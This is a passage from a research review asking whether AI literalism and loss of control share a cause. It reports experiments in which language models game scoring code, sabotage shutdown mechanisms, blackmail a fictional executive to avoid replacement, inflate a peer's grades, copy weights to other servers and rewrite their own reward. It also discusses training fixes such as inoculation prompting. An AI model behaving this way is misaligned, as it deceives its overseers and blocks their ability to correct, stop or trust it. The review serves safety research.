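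|---|---|---|---|
| Mother stays inside | 98.99% | 1% | 5% |
| Firefighter carries her out | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Explosion, owner survives to press | 0.009% | 80% | about 0% |
| Explosion, owner dies | 0.001% | 9% | 45% |

The button cuts the chance of an explosion from 89 to 45 percent but raises the owner's chance of dying from 9 to 45 percent, because the pump now discards only the explosions that leave someone able to press it. The device produces a literal result and removes the owner's means of correction, although it understands nothing about fires, mothers or buttons. But the two harms come from separate settings. Removing the penalty for pressing the button would bring the owner's risk back to 9 percent but would not stop the explosions.

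If the wish also forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that people can safely make a wish only to a genie that shares all the values behind it. In a note added in 2024, he objects to readers who take the story as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. The pump isn't an AI, and the story is about how much has to go into a machine's goals.

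Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the same distinction to AI in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In its central passage, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger argues that programmers have to write the first version of a machine's goal while their own understanding of human values is still poor. The machine may later understand those values far better than they do, but it still acts on the goal they wrote. Telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, because they have to program that instruction too, and no "ghost in the machine" will read it charitably.

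This reply answers Loosemore for any machine whose programmers wrote out its goal in advance. Nobody writes out a language model's goal this way, so the reply works for a language model only if training gave it a motive other than doing what people mean.

### Did language models change the argument?

Training can teach a system things that people can't spell out. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel notes that the classic thought experiments rely on how hard it is to state human preferences precisely, but machine learning often produces behaviour that is just as hard to state.

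Barnett makes the fullest case that this should change people's minds. He separates the problem of obtaining an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI care about those judgments. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to present both as hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had gone a long way towards solving the first. People could describe an outcome to it and usually get a sensible verdict. It also generally did what they intended rather than what they literally said.

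Barnett grants that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. He argues that developers could use GPT-4's understanding, because a model that answers questions could supply the judgments for a better objective. They could not do this with a system that understood values but kept quiet or lied about them.

Part of Barnett's evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares, also of MIRI, about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, has a broom fill a cauldron. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

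Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step, because the complexity of human wishes has to get into a machine's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would need bearings but was never held back by a lack of them. Soares had similarly argued that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and work out what people value, and that the hard part was making it care about those values.

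Bensinger said that the broom has the wrong goal, not the wrong beliefs. He argued that preferences should be harder to instil than knowledge because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, as the errors spoil its predictions and plans. A system with the wrong preferences can predict and plan as well as any other.

One commenter objected that developers can penalize unwanted choices in training just as they penalize wrong answers. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that producing diamonds, as its trainers wish, will serve that goal. It behaves exactly like a system that values diamonds, so its trainers have nothing to penalize. Like the red doors, the example shows that correct feedback may fail to select the right motive, but not that it usually does. Another commenter asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted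 human preferences and had none of its own. We can't tell from its good behaviour alone.

Barnett's narrower claim seems right. A broom that floods the room because nobody told it to keep the floor dry is a poor model of a system that can explain why flooding is bad. If a language model also judges outcomes well, developers can use it to score them and bring the reward closer to what they intend. That would be progress on answer (b), the misspecified objective, but it would not show that the trained system's learned goal matches the reward.

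### Three explanations of a literal result

Three explanations remain for why a system satisfied the words of an instruction but defeated its intention. The system may have misunderstood the intention. It may have understood but acted on something else, such as a habit of satisfying scorers. Or it may have understood and judged that the wording took priority over what the person probably meant.

| Explanation | Response to "that isn't what I meant" | Could it also explain loss of control? |
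|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood | It changes course | Only if it acts too fast to correct, or also misreads the order to stop |
| Something else moved it | It learns nothing new and may carry on | Yes, if being stopped would frustrate that other motive |
| It gave the wording priority | It changes course only if the new words outrank the old | Yes, if it ranks its original task above a later order to stop |

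Misunderstanding is the easiest of the three to fix. If a coding agent believed that "make the tests pass" allowed it to rewrite the tests, one sentence of explanation should correct it. A system that only misunderstands is trying to do what the person meant, so it has no reason to resist correction.

Understanding what people intend doesn't restrain an agent that is motivated by something else. That understanding may even help it predict when people will object and want to stop it. Whether it then resists depends on the further conditions that apply to any goal, including whether it can access its off switch and how much weight it puts on allowing shutdown.

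Following an instruction's exact wording is sometimes right. Someone who tells an agent never to touch the payroll files may want it to obey even when it is confident they would welcome an exception. This becomes dangerous when the agent treats its first instruction as binding and a later "stop" as an interruption. Developers could address that by ranking stop commands above tasks, but this wouldn't correct a habit of satisfying scorers.

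Acting on people's intentions does not guarantee that they stay in control either. An agent that cares about what its user wants could still block a shutdown if it is convinced that the user is making a mistake. The robot in Russell's assistance game accepts the off switch because it is still unsure what people want. A robot that was already certain would learn nothing from people's attempt to press the switch, so it could be hard to stop.

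### What o3 said about its own cheating

Researchers can look for misunderstanding by asking a model about its own behaviour, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) did with OpenAI's o3. Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. The program also disabled a step needed to time it properly. In a code comment, o3 wrote that the program would do the real calculation whenever it ran outside the scorer.

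METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating did fit the user's intention. The mixed answers suggest that the question didn't simply prompt the model to confess, but they also leave misunderstanding as a possible explanation in some cases. An answer given afterwards also doesn't prove that the model had made the same judgment before it acted, although the comment in the code shows that it distinguished being scored from ordinary use.

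Human testers who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. Unclear instructions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the models cheated. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

In the same work, METR reworded the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each wording. "Please do not cheat" made no difference. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR expects that the model could tell the scenario was contrived, and notes that models may treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. A model that did so would be misunderstanding the setting, even if it knew what the words meant.

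Cheating also varied greatly with the kind of task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on one large collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. The second collection may also have been harder, and METR used different agent software for it. METR suspects that automatically scored tests are more like the settings where models learned to chase high scores than the settings where they learned to follow people's wishes.

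The best explanation for o3's behaviour on the graphics-chip task is that it understood the intention but acted on a different motive. The same explanation fits the later agents that noted a rule against cheating and then ignored it. In these tests, however, the motive that overrode the intention didn't make o3 hide from its operators or resist them. METR found that o3 usually described its cheating openly, in both its reasoning and its output, and that much of the code it produced failed in ways that were easy to notice.

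## Do language models resist shutdown to finish the task or to survive?

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models some easy maths problems and interrupted them partway through. OpenAI's o3, which usually described its cheating openly in METR's tests, interfered with attempts to switch it off. A model might resist shutdown because it still has problems to solve, or because it tends to keep itself running whatever its task. The single-cause claim can explain the first motive fairly easily, since the model was asked to solve the problems. The second is harder to explain this way, because nobody asked the model to keep itself running.

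### Palisade's maths problems

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model works in a closed computing environment, requests maths problems one at a time, and submits all its answers at the end. After the third problem, a notice warns that the computer will shut down when the model requests another. A model that requests the next problem and allows the shutdown therefore never submits its answers. A trial counted as resistance only if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism.

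Models resisted shutdown less often when the prompt told them to allow it. In an early round of Palisade's tests, with 100 trials per model, o3 resisted 79 times when its instructions didn't mention shutdown. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted 9 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3 times. When Palisade added the words "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 resisted 7 times, and Gemini and Claude complied every time.

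In later, larger rounds of tests, eight of the thirteen models resisted at least once in 1,000 trials when the prompt didn't mention shutdown, and six still did when told to allow it, according to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*. A single case was enough to count, and the models' rates differed enormously. Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, resisted in 92.6 percent of trials without the instruction and 72 percent with it. Its predecessor, Grok 3, usually allowed the shutdown.

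Palisade also moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers set standing rules for a model. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed it less often there, even though OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users' instructions. Grok 4's resistance rose to 97 percent. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes that figure to stricter wording, but the move to the system prompt is a likelier reason, because the instruction had lowered Grok 4's rate when it was in the user's message. Palisade doesn't know why the position has this effect.

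Some critics said the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Palisade therefore tried clearer prompts. When it told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", a model called codex-mini still prevented it in 47 percent of trials. In the strongest version, Palisade wrote that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell with stricter wording, but Live Science reports that o3 and other models still resisted.

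When Palisade asked models to explain their behavior, the models often wrote that they had sabotaged the shutdown and had needed to finish the task. These explanations are weak evidence, because some models also wrote that they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when the actual instruction was the opposite.

Palisade tested more directly for a survival motive with two changes of wording. When it replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down", resistance fell in o3 but not in the other models. When it warned that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model tested. This seems to support a survival motive, but Palisade thought the warning so unrealistic that the models had probably recognized the situation as fiction.

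Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. An independent experimenter tried a prompt that fits this explanation. Under its scoring rule, the model earned points for the maths until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. In 100 trials each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted and codex-mini resisted once. With a version of the "never run again" warning added, no model resisted more than twice. The models behaved much as if they were trying to earn points. The experimenter had adjusted the prompt using o4-mini and codex-mini, so their results may understate how often they resist, but o3 wasn't used in the adjustments.

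### What Gemini wrote before it resisted

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, investigated the same behaviour in 2025 by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. They rebuilt Palisade's environment from its published transcripts and defined compliance more strictly. They counted Gemini as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown, and not if it tried to save its answers first.

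| Situation | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and say to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also rank shutdown above everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

In the 93 percent of trials outside the first row's 7 percent, Gemini often just tried to submit its answers early, so not all of those trials were sabotage.

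Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89 percent of those trials, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. One DeepMind researcher compared this to an escape room, where players who hear that picking up a key will end the game may take the announcement as another puzzle. A critic instead gave the example of a maths quiz. If the instructions say to let go of your pen when someone comes to take it, you don't hide the pen. This is a fair argument that the instructions were clear by ordinary standards, but the strange setting could still have misled Gemini about the exercise's purpose.

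Besides ranking the orders, the wording that removed the resistance included instructions for Gemini not to worry about the maths once the notice arrived, and to keep requesting problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. With these changes, Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, which suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3 percent. The same wording produced no resistance from o3 or o4-mini in 500 trials.

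The last two rows of the table are the best evidence against a survival motive. A model that wanted to keep running would have more reason to resist if it expected to be wiped, yet Gemini complied every time. Such a model would also have reason to resist after handing in its answers, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all accepted shutdown at that point without special wording.

Palisade and DeepMind used different environments, but their prompts explain much of the gap between their results. DeepMind ran Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment, and they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant did the reverse and tested DeepMind's style of wording in Palisade's environment. o4-mini resisted in about 15 percent of 100 trials with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4 percent in Palisade's larger sample,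 and never resisted with DeepMind's style of wording. Telling a model that shutdown comes first is therefore not always enough, and some models also need instructions on what to do about the task they are abandoning. Neither DeepMind nor the BlueDot project tested Grok 4, the most resistant model, so its 97 percent resistance rate remains unexplained.

One of Palisade's researchers later agreed with Nanda that the resistance came substantially from a drive to complete tasks, and said Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive. The researcher added that people can find a prompt to remove almost any behaviour if they search long enough, so it matters how hard each side looked. Palisade had found the resistance in roughly the second setup it tried. DeepMind didn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and said resistance could return in a modified environment.

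### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

In the discussion that followed, Nanda distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it infers that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its assigned task. In the general kind, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself across tasks. Nanda thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind fully explained the maths experiment. He didn't rule out the general kind, but he no longer counted this experiment as evidence for it.

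Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where researchers discuss AI safety, replied that instrumental convergence predicts the narrow kind. Suppose a thousand people give the same model a thousand different jobs. Each copy can independently infer that it can't finish its job while switched off, so all of them may resist even if no goal carries over between them. Habryka also thought "ambiguity" was the wrong description of the result. A model may infer that avoiding shutdown would help its task but give more weight to an explicit order to allow shutdown. In the earlier shutdown calculation, such an order raises the weight on allowing shutdown without changing the value of the task.

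Nanda and Habryka agreed about most of the facts, but disagreed about how far written instructions can control a model. Nanda was much less worried about a model that takes its goals from the prompt than about one with lasting goals of its own, because developers could add a rule to the prompt that obeying people comes before everything else. He called the first kind "a powerful and dangerous tool" and the second "a dangerous agent in its own right". Habryka expected a rule about shutdown to prevent only resistance to shutdown. It might not stop the model from, say, reporting its user to the government, and nobody can list every harmful step that would help with some task. He also expected the reasoning that leads to such steps to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

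The maths experiment can't settle that disagreement, since every successful prompt mentioned shutdown explicitly. A participant in the discussion asked whether a general statement such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would have worked as well. Nanda doubted it, because the model didn't know what the user intended in such a peculiar situation. This somewhat weakens his hope for a general rule, which would have to work in peculiar situations too.

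The difference between the two readings matters a great deal for the single-cause claim. On Nanda's reading, a model that blocks shutdown to finish some maths problems is following instructions badly by putting the first order above the second, much as the enchanted broom kept fetching water, and a better instruction fixes the problem. Answer (b), a badly specified objective, predicts this. DeepMind accordingly described the result as evidence of accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm, rather than evidence of a model with its own agenda. If a model had a lasting drive to survive, correcting its instructions would not remove that drive.

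Even on Nanda's reading, the instruction to solve the maths problems was fine. DeepMind had to correct what the prompt said about shutdown, and a clearer description of the maths would not have had the same effect. The resistance under the explicit prompts in Palisade's study is even harder to explain as literal obedience. A model that prevents shutdown after being told to allow it, even if its task is unfinished, has disobeyed that order. Any cause shared by literal obedience and loss of control would then have to lie in training, where Palisade also looks for it.

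The o3 results also suggest that wording affects the two failures differently. METR's request not to cheat had no effect on o3's cheating, while DeepMind's instructions completely stopped o3's resistance to shutdown. The comparison is rough, since METR added only a sentence or so and DeepMind revised its prompt after seeing what confused Gemini.

### Blackmail without a goal to protect

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is harder to reconcile with a purely narrow explanation. It placed 16 models in fictional companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

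In many of the scenarios, the model's assigned goal clashed with the company's plans, so it might have used blackmail to protect that goal. Anthropic therefore also tested a version with no assigned goal, where the only clear conflict was the replacement itself. According to the emails, the new model would have the same goals as the old one. This resembles the imagined test in which HAL's crew has a second computer ready to complete the mission. A model that acted only to get the work done should have accepted its replacement, but most models still used blackmail.

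*Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports that, with one exception, models behaved harmlessly when Anthropic removed both the threat to the model and the threat to its goals. The threat therefore mattered, but a reaction to it needn't come from a drive to survive. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that the new model might not really have the same goals, or that their removal must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup. The scenario was also highly artificial, since a model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail.

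Researchers have since found that small changes to such scenarios can have large effects. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Gemini sabotaged the work in a self-preserving way in 6.2 percent of runs. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced this to 0.2 percent. That looks like a response to danger. In the maths experiment, by contrast, the prospect of being wiped made no difference once the prompt ranked shutdown first. But Gemini's sabotage also fell further when the researchers removed phrases describing the model as a powerful agent in a sandbox, which suggests that it was partly responding to the kind of story the prompt resembled.

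A separate experiment at Google DeepMind traced Gemini's blackmail to the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. The researchers trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a finished Gemini model, and it was willing to blackmail. When they used the same prompts with answers from the training data of Olmo, an open model from another developer, the behaviour did not persist. Answers to role-playing prompts, a small fraction of the total, were enough to produce the blackmail. The researchers concluded that Gemini often blackmails because it tends to play roles.

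Anthropic looked for a cause even earlier in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the blackmail seen in Claude 4, and heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". If that is right, old stories about machine rebellion contributed to the behaviour they describe. Both explanations differ from Palisade's, because a model can pick up a role from text or example answers without ever being rewarded for staying on. They also make it hard to call the blackmail literal obedience, since no one had asked the models to protect themselves.

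*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that involves no blackmail and no unfinished work. A model decides whether a company should replace an old system with a new one that has better test scores, once as the old system and once as the new one. If it judges only by the scores, its decision should be the same in both roles.

### Models that protect other models

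If models also protect other models, a drive to survive can't fully explain why they resist shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), from researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model had to grade another model's answers, and company policy required shutting down any system that scored below a threshold. The answers were bad enough that honest grading would get the peer shut down. Nobody asked the grader to protect its peer. It only had a record of their past games, which described them as anything from trusting partners to persistent rivals.

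All eight models acted to protect a peer at least some of the time. They inflated its marks, turned off the shutdown setting or copied its weights to another server, at rates of up to 99 percent. They did this even for peers with a poor record, though more for trusted ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and call the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more when a peer was present, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent when it was alone.

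Resisting shutdown let a model finish its assigned task in Palisade's experiment, but in the California study, protecting a peer from shutdown spoiled the task. A drive to finish the task therefore doesn't explain the behavior. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind had found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage depended largely on prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve a goal, and almost disappeared without them. Dawn Song, who led the California study, said its prompts contained no such language, but they weren't entirely neutral. The supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, includes the standard text added to each prompt, which told agents that they didn't need permission and should keep working until they had nothing left to do. This might make agents bolder, but it doesn't explain why they would use that freedom to help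 a peer.

Some of the scenarios also allowed an innocent explanation. In one, the company asked a model to clear a server that held the peer's weights but didn't forbid it to copy files elsewhere first. A careful employee might well have saved a backup. The follow-up paper includes versions in which the company says it no longer needs the weights or forbids any transfer, so a model that still copies them is plainly disobeying. The grading scenario is less ambiguous from the start, because a wrong answer marked as right is a false grade however one reads the request.

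An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. For Gemini 3 Flash, its results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the peer, which is evidence against AI systems having a special loyalty to each other.

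The California researchers do not know the cause, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) stresses that "peer-preservation" describes only what the models did and doesn't imply real intent. The researchers' possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in training data, and a genuine motive to preserve others. Another is that safety training taught the models to avoid harm and they applied the lesson too broadly. This last explanation fits the result with human employees well. It would be a form of goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a sensible aversion to harm but applies it where its operators want an honest grade. That would support answer (c), an unintended learned goal.

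Misunderstanding seems an unlikely explanation for at least one of the models, Kimi K2.5. The replication used a second model to classify Kimi's written reasoning, and in 99 percent of the cases where Kimi protected its peer, that reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a reason for going ahead.

The replication also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at successive stages of training. The sum of its misbehaviour rates across four categories was 16.3 after training on example answers, 17.5 after training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and 15.1 in the finished version. This model therefore already had the tendency before the later stages of training began.

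## Does training that rewards cheating also produce resistance to control?

The models that blackmailed executives or protected their peers had already finished training, so almost any part of that training could have produced the behaviour. Researchers can test the single-cause claim more directly by teaching a model to cheat on ordinary tasks, then checking whether it also interferes with people's attempts to monitor, correct or stop it. If it does so more often than a model that had the same training without the cheating, learning to cheat is at least part of the cause.

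### From mild gaming to rewriting the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an early experiment of this kind, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 percent of attempts, but neither retraining the models to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless got rid of it.

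The special series of environments may not be necessary. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller OpenAI models could start gaming a task just by reflecting on their earlier attempts at it. After further training on high-scoring outputs, GPT-4o-mini edited its own reward function in very rare cases.

Developers correct a model through its reward, so a model that rewrites its reward weakens their control. But the rewriting may only be another way to get a higher score, like the cheating in the milder environments. This makes it hard to tell whether training has produced resistance to control or just more serious cheating.

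In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, including Denison's. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured what it meant to measure, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. Denison's study received "proceed with caution" on all three. The team's overall verdict on reward hacking was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. Their main doubt was whether models would learn to tamper with rewards without such artificial training.

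The review defines loss of control more broadly than this report does. Its definition covers any failure of a system to interpret commands sensibly or act on what people intend that leaves developers unable to reliably predict or steer it. A model that follows the wording of an instruction but ignores its purpose could meet this definition, which would make literal obedience itself a form of loss of control. In their assessment, however, Uuk and colleagues concentrate on systems that seek power and resist human oversight.

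### Learning from harmless cheats

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant cheats at low-stakes tasks. For example, a user might ask for a heartfelt thank-you note and explain that a program will score it by counting words such as "grateful". The assistant then writes a note that keeps repeating "grateful". After this training, the models also cheated in new settings. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers unrelated to cheating and tried to evade shutdown.

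Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow type of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in many other areas. The shutdown result is directly relevant to the single-cause claim, but these models learned to cheat by imitating examples rather than by being rewarded for it. The experiment therefore shows what can follow from learning to cheat, but it does not test the effect of a flawed reward.

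*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the wider misalignment in GPT-4.1 with the same data. Models trained on a comparison set of very similar conversations without the cheating did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect.

### Cheating in Anthropic's coding environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told a pretrained Anthropic model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program before any test could run. They put this information either in the prompt or in invented documents added to the model's training data. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products, and the model learned to cheat.

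The model also changed in ways unrelated to passing tests. According to The Decoder, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. Jose and Stastny (2026) add in *Shallow Beliefs* that models in this study sabotaged safety research. This comes closer to resisting control, because developers rely on that research to find and correct bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid's team found no increase in misalignment after the model had learned from the invented documents and before it began reinforcement learning, which suggests that the documents did not cause any of this by themselves.

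They then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences between answers guide the reward. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed the misalignment in chat-like tests but left as much as 70 percent of it in some tests where the model worked as an agent, so a developer who ran only chat-like tests would have missed it.

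### Replications on open models

Anthropic's environments and model weights are private, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did so at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI. They started from Anthropic's six tests and made the grading stricter, because the original graders sometimes scored gibberish or confusion as bad intent.

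Two of those tests produced most of the misalignment. In the monitor test, a model learns that its company will soon install a system that can detect misalignment by reading the model's internal workings. The model has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In the colleague test, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent the evidence.

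| Model that learned to cheat | How it knew about the cheats | Average over six tests | Acted against the monitor | Framed the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
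| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most models whose prompts mentioned the cheats did worse on these two tests than models trained with the loopholes closed. But GPT-OSS 120B barely changed, and its misalignment fell in another version of the experiment. Golechha and colleagues concluded that they could reliably produce cheating but not wider misalignment.

A high average score doesn't mean that a model resists oversight, because only the monitor test measures that. The first Olmo 7B run trained on documents framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials but acted against the monitor in only 4 percent. GPT-OSS 20B showed roughly the opposite pattern.

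Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained it five times on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, in an environment with two loopholes: it could pass by exiting early or by writing the expected answers into the program. For comparison, they trained other copies with those loopholes closed. Their misalignment score combined eight ratings from simulated conversations with results from the monitor and colleague tests. This score rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

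This is close to the closed-loophole test of a shared cause described at the start. Rewarding cheating did contribute to wider misalignment in this model, but the monitor test was only one of the score's ten parts, and none was a simple shutdown test.

Other attempts have failed to find this effect. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, both learned to cheat often after reinforcement learning in a varied set of programming environments, and they also cheated in some unfamiliar environments. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes acted against the monitor, as it had before the training. The researchers had not told these models about the cheats beforehand, which may be why the cheating did not lead to wider misbehavior, although the training may also have been too weak or too concentrated on software tasks. Uuk and colleagues warn that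 null results attract less attention than striking positive ones, so the published record may make the effect look more common than it is.

### Rewarding the same cheats with permission

Inoculation prompting changes how a model interprets what it is learning. Developers reward the same exploits as before but add a statement to the training prompt that cheating is acceptable, then test the model without it. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts included the line "Your only goal is to pass the tests" and described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case.

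Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish during training, the training did less to make it use Spanish in general.

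A prompt that permits cheating may reduce how much a model changes when it is fine-tuned on examples of cheating. Fine-tuning pushes up the logit of the example response, the number that determines its probability. The push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model would already give that response. If the model would give a cheating answer only 10 percent of the time, 1 − p is 0.9. If the prompt raises that probability to 90 percent, 1 − p falls to 0.1, and training changes the model much less.

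The prompt's effect depends on its meaning. Tan and colleagues tried four prompts on models learning to write insecure code. A general one ("You are a malicious, evil assistant") and a specific one about hidden errors both reduced the wider misalignment. A prompt that closely resembled the specific one but didn't mention errors did not reduce it.

| Study | Model and training | Wider misalignment after inoculation |
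|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic model, reinforcement learning | 75 to 90 percent lower |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B, reinforcement learning | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on examples of cheating | Significantly lower |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B, reinforcement learning | No clear benefit |

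Golechha's result comes from a single run for each prompt. The researchers penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, and they later found that removing this penalty tends to produce more misalignment, so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent. But the highest misalignment rates on their monitor and colleague tests came from inoculated models, so developers can't assume the method always works. Anthropic nonetheless adopted inoculation in training Claude.

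### Is the flawed reward enough?

In the two successful reinforcement-learning experiments, the scorer still rewarded bad programs and the inoculated models still learned to cheat, but much less misalignment spread to other behavior. The flawed reward was therefore not enough to cause the wider misalignment by itself. It did contribute, since closing the loopholes also prevented that misalignment. The other cause seems to be what the model learns about its own conduct, which may be that cheating is a permitted exercise or that it is the kind of system that defies people to achieve its goals.

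The Decoder reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to sabotage and lie after training with prompts that strongly warned against cheating. The reward was again the same, but the models were now earning it by disobeying. GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, still cheated but showed no wider misalignment after further training with extreme warnings that cheating was evil and unsafe.

A supporter of answer (b) could reply that inoculation does correct the specification. A reward is misspecified only relative to what people want, and a prompt that permits cheating makes the stated request match the reward. The shared cause would then be a conflict between the request and the reward, which developers can remove by changing either one.

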